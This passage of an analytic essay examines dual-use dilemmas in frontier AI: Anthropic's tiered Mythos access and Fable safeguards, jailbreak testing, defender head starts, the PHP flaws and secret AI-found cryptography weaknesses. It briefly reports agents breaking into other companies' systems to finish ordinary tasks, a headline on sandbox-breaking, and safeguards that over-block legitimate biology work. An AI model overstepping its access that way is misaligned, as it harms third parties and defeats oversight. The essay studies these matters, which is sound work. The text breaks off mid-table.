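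The company kept this arrangement for the next two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model. The results below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovering published flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity tasks) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |

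The first test covered 1,829 known flaws, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Finding known flaws is not quite the same as finding new ones, but an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists stricter requirements for higher levels of access to Mythos. An individual, such as a freelance bug hunter, can apply only for Defense Access. The applicant must show a government photo ID and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

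Red Team Access is open only to organizations, which must run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. A testing firm must also show evidence of its work, such as public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent client reference or similar document. Up to 75 people per organization can have access.

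Specialized Access, which covers tests of systems such as power grids, has a limit of 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities at every level.

### Whether the pair is a harmless variant

For most people, Fable is close to a harmless variant of Mythos. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the older model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. An accountant or a novelist gets nearly all the benefit of the model without access to its hacking capabilities.

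Fable blocks the writing of exploits, which is part of a security engineer's job, but Mythos would be as useful to a criminal as to the engineer. No single set of safeguards can allow the engineer's work while preventing criminal use, so Anthropic varies the safeguards by customer.

Removing knowledge from a model leaves little for a thief or a clever user to recover, but Fable has the same underlying capability as Mythos, and anyone who stole its weights would have Mythos. How harmless the pair is therefore depends entirely on how well Anthropic's classifiers, vetting and security work. If all three worked perfectly, Anthropic would have a harmless variant without having changed the model, but in practice it has only a partial one.

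Some of the failures matter less than they seem. The software developer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the older model that takes over blocked requests. An attacker who succeeds only this way gains little, because the older model was already on sale.

### Checking the user instead of the text

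Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues for varying access by user. His example is a question about which surface features of a virus are recognized by human antibodies. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might someone who wants to design a virus that escapes the immune system. As with a request to find flaws in code, both people can type the same words, so a classifier based only on the text will either block the researcher's request or allow the attacker's.

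Attackers can lie convincingly about who they are. They can also split an obviously harmful request into a series of ordinary questions and put the answers together. Wybitul therefore wants developers to refuse questions in this gray zone by default and answer them only for people whose credentials they have checked. Proof of identity might be enough for moderately risky subjects, while the riskiest would require something like a government certificate for handling dangerous germs.

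Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask the same gray-zone question, 990 honest and 10 attackers, and that the developer's checks admit 90 percent of the honest people and 10 percent of the attackers.

| Policy | Honest people helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Answer everyone | 990 | 10 |
| Answer verified users | 891 | 1 |

Checking users is much better than refusing everyone or answering everyone if one attacker can do only limited harm. But it does not dominate either policy. Compared with refusing everyone, it helps one attacker, and compared with answering everyone, it turns away 99 honest people.

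Wybitul argues that verification can be strictly better than refusing, because legitimate users gain access and the developer can make the checks tough enough to deter nearly all attackers. Deterring nearly all of them is probably enough for most cybersecurity requests, but it may not be enough for a question whose answer could help someone start a pandemic.

Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user, and that requiring one for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of requests. He did not test a working system, but Anthropic's program now does much of what he proposes.

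Verification also falls short because the argument depends on both who is asking and why, and a passport shows only who is asking. A qualified tester may take a bribe or hold a grudge, and a criminal may steal a qualified tester's account. This is presumably why Anthropic also limits the number of users, requires customers to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and monitors what they do.

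### Refused users and failed safeguards

A low average refusal rate can obscure how severely safeguards hinder a few people. At launch, Fable 5 sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, so a virologist could hardly use it for work, while most other customers never noticed. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse of biology could be catastrophic.

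The safeguards also affect work unrelated to security or biology. On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, they lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on tasks that don't involve cybersecurity, according to paddo.

Better classifiers have since reduced the burden on honest users. Pogorelec reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the new version is better overall, because it helps honest users without helping attackers, whereas simply relaxing the rules would have helped both.

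Testing gives limited assurance that safeguards will hold. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. The British government's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Three days after the launch, the model was suspended because the US government feared a jailbreak.

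Restricted access can fail too. According to VKTR, a business technology site, an unauthorized group reportedly got into Mythos within days of its launch. Unauthorized access does less lasting damage than leaked weights, because Anthropic can close the account. But a few days may be long enough for intruders to find a software flaw and write an attack.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic never expected to keep these abilities from attackers permanently. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the project's purpose as giving defenders "a head start".

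The argument depends on a difference between attack and defense. Once a company has repaired a flaw on every machine that had it, attackers cannot use that flaw however good their models later become, so even six months of access can do permanent good.

How much a head start helps defenders depends on how fast they can repair flaws. Suppose a set of programs contains 10,000 serious flaws, and defenders with a new model find all of them in the first month. If they can repair 500 a month, a six-month head start leaves 7,000 for attackers to find. If they can repair 2,000 a month, none are left after five months. A model that found flaws twice as fast would not change either result.

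Repair has been the weak point. By May 22, 2026, the project's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The number of flaws fell at every step of the process:

- Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity.
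- Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and 1,094 to be as severe as the model had thought.
- Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers.
- Maintainers had fixed 75.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. By then, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, including less serious ones, to 281 projects, which had fixed 97 of them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

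Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that period had only just begun. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. The volunteers were also overloaded.

The first reason was much weaker by September, when the 90 days had passed for everything reported by May. The security company VulnCheck counted only 202 findings that maintainers had fixed, or 0.8 percent of the total. Fewer than one in ten findings had reached a maintainer, and about 8 percent of those had a confirmed fix.

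The head start has helped much more where the people who find a flaw can also change the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model anyone could buy.

Funding may narrow this difference. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund pays in credits for using Claude, which can help a volunteer write a repair but cannot give the volunteer the time to check it.

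A head start also has to be renewed with each model, because a browser that is safe from attackers using this year's model may not be safe once they have next year's. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says each round of work on Firefox has left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 made roughly twice as many discoveries as Mythos 5.1.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. They were a hard test of the argument for a head start, but less a test of Anthropic's program, because researchers had found them with help from OpenAI's and Google's models.

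Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, traces the flaws back more than a decade. In 2024 researchers noticed several worrying bugs in PHP but could not find a way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

The plan was to announce the PHP flaws and their fixes together, but details leaked first, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). PHP released the fixes on October 21. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier.

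Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* OpenAI's view that advanced AI found the problem before attackers did. That may be true, but attackers had caught up before the repair was ready.

Releasing a patch also left most of the work undone. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that large-scale attempts began shortly afterwards and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. Alspach reports that the security firm WatchTowr saw attempts against both flaws on October 21 but did not establish how many organizations the attackers had broken into.

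On October 26, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that another flaw would not get an emergency fix. Even so, by the end of the month Whittaker wrote that the defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking.

On balance, the case supports giving defenders early access. Without Calif's work, the flaws might have remained until an attacker with a good model found a way to exploit them, and nobody would have been preparing a repair. In the end, though, the benefit was only a matter of days, and it depended on website operators acting quickly. If the researchers' discovery had leaked earlier, it could have started the attacks.

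The history also illustrates why defenders need a model that can write attacks as well as find flaws. People had known about bugs in PHP for two years but did not fix them until Calif produced a working attack. Fable's safeguards are meant to block the production of such attacks.

### When there is nothing to patch

A head start helps much less against a pathogen than against a software flaw. PHP's maintainers could write one repair and let every website download it within hours. If a model reveals a mutation that would let a flu virus escape existing vaccines, people would need a new vaccine, which would have to go through the same slow steps as in the bird flu case and might not work against the next altered virus.

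Some preparations, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks, work against many germs, and early warning could speed them up. But they take years and only reduce the danger. Restricted access therefore has to keep attackers out for a long time in biology, whereas in software it can succeed by delaying them.

Anthropic has a good reason to be stricter about biology, but the benefits it withholds are also large. It tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes to a virus used to deliver gene therapies affect the assembly of its outer shell. Without special training for the task, Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated protein models. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic now lets life scientists apply for access with adjusted safeguards, but if it approves the wrong person, no repair will limit the damage.

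A software repair helps only if owners install it, and many servers with outdated PHP may stay that way for years. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance and two other organizations, quoted by CyberScoop, says that in the near term organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

### Who gets the advantage

Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. As of June, it had given access to about 200. Organizations had lobbied it for access for two months, according to Axios, and a large bank can do that more easily than a town hospital.

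Choosing the organizations with the most widely used software was reasonable. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a hospital that uses it becomes safer without needing access to Mythos. But nobody scans the custom program the hospital commissioned for its records. Access is also a commercial advantage, because a security firm with the best model can outcompete an equally honest firm still waiting for a decision. Reviews for Red Team Access are supposed to take two weeks but have been taking longer.

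Firms outside the United States have a further reason to complain, since the US government takes part in decisions about the highest tier. Wybitul foresaw a related problem, which is that some countries do not issue the certificates a developer might ask for. He suggests that developers work with regional authorities and, in the meantime, review such cases by hand.

Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if they are outside the verification program. They get a list of flaws and a way to track repairs, but not a general assistant for hacking. This limited access lets more companies benefit from the model, though a list of flaws would also help a criminal if the tool accepted someone else's code.

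OpenAI takes a similar approach and, according to Axios, was already vetting security researchers and organizations when Anthropic released Fable 5. Its GPT-6 Cyber focuses on cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic gives vetted customers its general-purpose model with fewer safeguards. This difference matters little to applicants, because in both cases a company decides whether they are trustworthy. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61 percent on CyScenarioBench, but each company's score comes from different tasks, so the figure doesn't show which company's customers have the better tool.

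#### The charge of self-interest

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, objects that almost nobody has fixed the ones it found, and says people have to trust Anthropic because it refuses to release details.

He was right about the repairs. His doubts about the model are harder to accept, since Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with an earlier Claude model in an earlier version of Firefox. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Neither result compares the model with every rival at finding flaws, but both came from outside Anthropic.

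The complaint about secrecy raises a small dual-use dilemma. Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would let outsiders check Anthropic's claims, but it would also let criminals exploit the flaw. For many flaws, Anthropic responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of the details, a fingerprint that reveals nothing by itself. Once the flaw is fixed and the details are public, anyone can check that they match the hash, which proves that Anthropic had them when it said it did. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash how serious the flaw is.

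Others find the timing suspicious. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company began selling a public version less than three months after calling the model too disruptive for existing safeguards. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026) summarizes the cynical view that the warnings and the exclusive access helped Anthropic's market position as it prepared to sell shares. It also reports the opposite criticism, that nobody should offer such a capability to the public.

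Anthropic had said in April that it was working toward a general release, so the release was not a reversal. But outsiders can't easily judge whether its safeguards went from inadequate to adequate in the week between its two announcements in June. Some restrictions also directly protect Anthropic's business. Fable 5's classifiers screen for attempts to train competing models on its answers, which Anthropic justifies by the danger that such models would lack safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* covers a controversial limit at launch on prompts about building AI, which the company later modified.

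A restriction can be both profitable and right, but here the company that profits also decides who is admitted. An applicant it rejects can only wait seven days and apply to the same company again. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like it. Such a body could also hear appeals from people denied access, and it would have less reason to favor a good customer over a hospital with little money.

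## The cryptography findings of late 2026 and what to publish

When researchers find a flaw in a program, they can tell its maintainers privately and publish the details once it is fixed. This is much harder when the flaw is in mathematics that banks, websites and phones worldwide depend on. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic published some of the results, and both Anthropic and OpenAI kept others secret.

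### The papers and the secret findings

Cryptography protects data with mathematical puzzles that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Today's web mostly relies on two kinds, RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" methods. The leading ones use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical puzzle is to find the grid point nearest to a given position.

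On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices by an internal Claude model, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. It runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, so as the size *n* of the puzzle grows, the work grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any fixed power of *n*. One such function is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. When *n* is 1,024, it equals 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸. An attack can therefore be an enormous advance in theory and still need far more steps than anyone could carry out.

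The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the main US post-quantum standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026), which sets those standards, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

The secret findings concern cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that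 the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public first heard of these findings on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American ones, and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed them. The agencies did not name any algorithms.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. On December 3 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In their joint statement, the companies announced restricted access to the findings and new safeguards, but no pause. A day later, Reuters' sources said that both companies and Google had already paused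 such work at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October (Reuters story carried by Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). By December 8 the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If Anthropic did pause in October, it still published the lattice papers in November.

### Why Anthropic published one set

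The six conditions for a dual-use dilemma give different results for the two sets of findings.

| Condition | Lattice papers | Secret findings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A weighty good use | Met. They test the methods that will protect much of the internet. | Met. They tell defenders which systems to replace first. |
| 2. A grave harm by new means | Not met for now. The attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. | Probably met. A practical attack could expose payments and private messages. |
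| 3. Harm through other people's misuse | Met only if the attack becomes practical. | Met. Spies and criminals could use them. |
| 4. No harmless variant | Not met. Full publication is already close to harmless. | Met. Every useful warning also helps an attacker a little. |
| 5. Comparable weight | Not met. The case for publishing is much stronger. | Not met for full publication, but plausibly met for some partial variants. |
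| 6. Difference-making | Met, mainly for the benefit. | Met until someone else finds the weaknesses. |

The decision to publish the lattice papers was therefore not a dilemma. Anthropic had already published similar work in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still choosing replacements for the old ones. Green makes an exception for the possibility that AI might undermine all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

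Publication also lets other people check a result. Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme. Subtler results need proofs, and even when a computer has checked a proof, an expert may have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Outsiders can't do any of this checking for the secret findings.

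Deciding not to publish the secret findings in full would also have been easy, because nobody could have replaced the affected systems in time. It is hard to decide how much to reveal, to whom and when. The answer depends partly on how soon someone else will find the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could. If, purely for illustration, there were a 5 percent chance each month that a hostile group would succeed, the chance would be 26 percent over six months, 71 percent over two years and 95 percent over five. Secrecy would then give good protection to an organization that changes its encryption in six months and very little to one that takes five years. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own changeover from several years away to the first half of 2027.

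An attack on encryption may also have to stay secret longer than a software flaw would, because new encryption does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Even after everyone has switched to new encryption, publishing an attack on the old kind could expose old medical records or the names of informants.

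### What a warning gives away

The companies and the government took three partial measures. They told the public that weaknesses existed without describing them, briefed some of the people affected in advance, and urged everyone to move to post-quantum methods.

The first variant suits cryptography better than it suited the bird flu papers. A health official looking for dangerous strains needed to know the mutations, which an attacker would also want to know. An engineer replacing an old cipher needs to know which cipher to replace but not how to break it, so a warning can in principle give defenders most of what they need while keeping the method secret.

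But attackers can also use a warning to decide where to look. Suppose a hostile laboratory could study 20 ciphers, one of which has a weakness it could find, and each takes a month to examine. On average, it will need ten and a half months to find the weak one, or a month and a half if a hint narrows the list to two. Even a warning that names no cipher helps the laboratory, because it shows that the search is worth funding.

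Outsiders narrowed the list within days. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had published guidance telling operators of sensitive systems to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects further clues. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use for weaknesses well short of a practical attack. Neither claim has official confirmation, but foreign intelligence services could read both.

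Vagueness also harms defenders. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, argues that people without solid information are panicking, and that a rushed change of encryption will cost more than a planned one and may take important systems offline. After Prince publicly named the two main families of cipher, continued official silence probably confused ordinary administrators more than it hindered capable attackers, although the exact curve and the method were still worth protecting.

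Moving to new methods also carries some risk. The urgency surprised Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. The lattice papers are a reminder of this, since they concern the mathematics everyone is moving to. This was a strong reason to publish them, because people who must leave one system quickly need to know whether the next one is sound. For the same reason, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to switch algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

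Warning the affected people first is difficult when almost everyone is affected. Someone who finds a flaw in PHP can tell its maintainers, but elliptic curves have no maintainers. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses, which its code-breakers might want to use. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of them, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information. Privately warning the NSA might increase the danger to a European bank or a foreign journalist.

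### Whether to keep looking

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports responsible disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect deployed systems, but she opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people gain confidence in a cipher when it survives attacks, so fewer attempts to break ciphers would leave everyone less sure which ones are safe. She also says that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on its success.

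Goldwasser's point about adversaries is weaker over months than over years, because a pause could be worthwhile even if it only delayed a hostile discovery until most systems had changed over.

The first argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security, and every new attack they develop adds to what could be stolen. Further work on RSA or elliptic curves may also do little for defenders, who already know they should replace both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the government's right to decide how companies conduct such research and who sees the results.

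This argument supports pausing only the development of attacks on systems that people are about to abandon. It is much weaker for post-quantum methods, where finding a weakness early could prevent the adoption of a bad standard. The reported restrictions seem broader. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. One of the sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and China did not pause, most of the lead in this field may be gone.

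Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." In the 1990s the US government tried to control the export and use of strong encryption programs, and eventually failed. The comparison is imperfect because millions of people wanted to use those programs, whereas few groups can yet develop a new attack with AI. But more will be able to as other companies' models improve.

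### When a model can repeat the discovery

Leo Szilard could reasonably ask Enrico Fermi to withhold the graphite measurement because repeating it required a laboratory, pure graphite and considerable skill. An AI company that withholds a mathematical result, however, may be selling access to the system that found it. If a customer can get the same result by asking that system the same question, withholding the paper protects very little.

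The customer doesn't have to be as skilled as the company's researchers, because many people can try. Suppose a released model has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a given weakness in each serious attempt. After 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is over 99 percent. If safeguards stop all but 10 of those attempts, that chance falls to about 5 percent, so the secrecy of the finding depends mostly on the safeguards. Most customers might not be able to afford the computing for a serious attempt, but a government probably could.

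Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have accepted this reasoning. Besides restricting access to the findings, they said they were increasing safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also tightened security around their most capable models, since a thief who stole one could try to find the weaknesses again without seeing the researchers' notes.

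These safeguards hinder honest cryptographers in a way that withholding a paper does not. A refusal to discuss one secret weakness would be a hint, so the safeguards have to cover a wider range of topics, including ones that honest cryptographers work on. Green hopes that AI will give the world more confidence in its new ciphers, but that depends on many cryptographers being able to use AI. Vetted access could help some of them, but a rule based on US clearances would exclude most cryptographers outside the US. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

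Filtering the training data is unlikely to help, because discovering a new weakness takes general mathematical skill. Safeguards would not last if the developer published the weights. A company that wants to keep such a finding secret therefore also has to keep the model's weights closed, and can only hope that rivals with equally capable models do the same.

A company can make this decision only if it knows what its model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI say this is why they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. If a pause stopped the tests, the models would still have those abilities, and a customer might be the first to discover them.

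## How the conditions change when the thing released is general-purpose

Jackson and Ramshaw had one result to publish or withhold, and they could say fairly precisely what a farmer or a terrorist might do with it. The developer of a general-purpose model has to decide about thousands of uses, some of which nobody has thought of yet. Philosophers mostly worked out the conditions for a dual-use dilemma with single experiments in mind, so they could assume four things that are doubtful for a general-purpose model: that there was one thing to release, that a person would do the harm, that few things were dangerous enough to count, and that the scientist facing the choice had no large financial stake in it.

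### The whole model, one capability or one answer

Suppose a developer scores three capabilities of a new model, with invented numbers that already allow for probability.

| Capability | Good | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday work, such as writing and programming | 900 | 50 |
| Finding software flaws | 100 | 90 |
| Detailed help with dangerous viruses | 10 | 200 |
| **Whole model** | **1,010** | **340** |

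If a point of harm counts for as much as a point of good, releasing the whole model is clearly better than withholding it. But withholding only the help with viruses would avoid 200 points of harm and lose only 10 points of good. A developer that looked only at the totals would release that help, which it should clearly withhold. It would also overlook its one hard decision, whether to release the help with software flaws, where the good and the harm are close, at 100 and 90 points.

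Adding up the good and harm from all of a model's uses can also produce a false dilemma. If the everyday work did only 240 points of good, the whole model would do 350 points of good and 340 of harm, and the developer might struggle to decide whether to release it. Without the help with viruses, the totals would be 340 and 140, and releasing the rest would be an easy decision, even if the question about software flaws remained hard.

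This only helps a developer that can separate the capabilities. On its own servers, it can block questions about viruses and answer questions about programming. Anyone who downloads the weights gets every capability they contain, so the developer has to judge an open-weight model as a whole, although it can withhold some capabilities by leaving data out of training. The right unit to judge is roughly the smallest part of a release that the developer can grant or withhold separately, and this depends on the form of release as much as on the model.

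A single answer to a single user is too small a unit to judge. Suppose a certain kind of answer has a one in ten million chance of leading to an attack. The risk from one such answer is negligible, but a model that gave 50 million of them a year would lead to five attacks a year on average. In practice, the developer is choosing a rule for everyone who sends the same kind of request, so it should judge the rule rather than each answer.

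A model without a set purpose is also hard to fit into the older definitions. Forge requires a primary purpose other than weapons, and Miller and Selgelid distinguish original users from secondary ones, but no use of a general-purpose model is clearly the primary or original one. Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis point out in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that this makes the benefits hard to quantify, whereas they can cite a list of 21 types of harm from language models. The benefits of a single capability are easier to assess, because a developer can at least ask vaccine researchers, for example, what they would gain from it.

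### Harm without a misuser

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, weeks after "rogue agents breached companies", the White House finished a plan for testing models.

Whether a breach like this is misuse depends on what people did. It is misuse if a criminal told an agent to break in, or if an employee carelessly gave an agent passwords it did not need and told it to finish the job at any cost. But if a careful user set an ordinary task and the agent broke into another company's computers to complete it, nobody misused the model, so the case does not meet the condition that the harm comes through other people's misuse.

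One response is to drop the condition. The victims lose as much either way, and the developer still has to weigh great benefits against a serious risk. The 2023 American definition listed evading human control alongside help with weapons. Hähnel mentions a similar case in biology, in which British researchers tried to make chickens resistant to bird flu and ended up with a virus that could replicate in human lung cells. An accident with such a virus could start an outbreak with no terrorist involved.

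The distinction between misuse and harm from the model itself is worth keeping because many remedies for misuse work only against people. Vetting keeps a model away from criminals, but it helps little if the model is dangerous even when honest people use it. In that case, the developer has to retrain the model, limit what it can reach or monitor what it does. The developer also bears more of the blame, since it cannot say that someone else directly caused the harm.

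Hähnel suggests that people might one day say that AI systems set their own purposes, which raises the question of whether the model itself could count as the misuser. Grinbaum and Adomaitis insist that digital agents are not moral agents and cannot take responsibility. Whatever is true of future systems, their view is the safer assumption when deciding on a release, because blaming the model would excuse the people who built it and could have tested it further.

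The term "dual use" is clearer if it covers only cases where someone misuses the thing released, and harm without a misuser is called an accident. Biologists already distinguish biosafety, which is about accidents, from biosecurity, which is about theft and misuse. But a developer still has to add the two risks together. Suppose a release would do 40 points of good, 30 of harm through misuse and 20 of harm through accidents. A team that studied only misuse or only accidents would approve it, although the total harm of 50 points is greater than the good.

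### Which models deserve the label

Even if accidents are excluded, the term "dual use" could apply to nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be very strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They apply the term only to things with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use.

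They then apply a category from the life sciences, "dual use research of concern", to AI, using seven kinds of worrying result that the NSABB listed in 2007. For example, the AI counterpart of making a vaccine ineffective is outpacing defenses such as fact-checking tools, and the counterpart of making a population more susceptible to a disease is making society more reliant on AI. They conclude that research on large language models and other generative AI belongs in the category.

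The analogies between biology and AI are too loose to help a company decide which of its models to hold back. In biology, the list covers a small number of experiments in a very large field, but in AI it covers most of the industry. Society's reliance on a technology does not single out AI models either, because society also relies on search engines. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to ban the research, and they value the label partly as a sign that politicians take the technology seriously. The label may be useful for that purpose.

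*Thorny Roses*, by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work done without harmful intent and, by contrast, sets no minimum amount of harm. The definition covers even a translation program that a stalker uses to read one person's messages. This breadth suits the paper's aim of getting researchers to think about misuse at all. Of the 48 people who completed its survey, 77 percent thought dual use was at least somewhat important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always.

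The definition may also be too narrow. Kaffee and colleagues focus on "violence", meaning harm without permission, and set aside "sanction", meaning harm that those in power regard as justified. Taken literally, the definition could exclude a government's lawful surveillance of its critics, even though survey respondents often mentioned surveillance as a harm.

Hähnel sorts risks by whether they are direct or "higher-order", who would misuse the technology, and who would be harmed. He does not set a threshold. A higher-order risk comes from other technologies that the original one helps people make. For example, someone could ask a language model to write a drug-design program like the one Urbina's company used, and then reverse the program's toxicity score. Rules about such programs would do little good if they did not also cover a model that could write one on request.

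The three proposals give different results for the same cases.

| Case | Grinbaum and Adomaitis: large-scale misuse? | Kaffee and colleagues: malicious reuse? | Hähnel: kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
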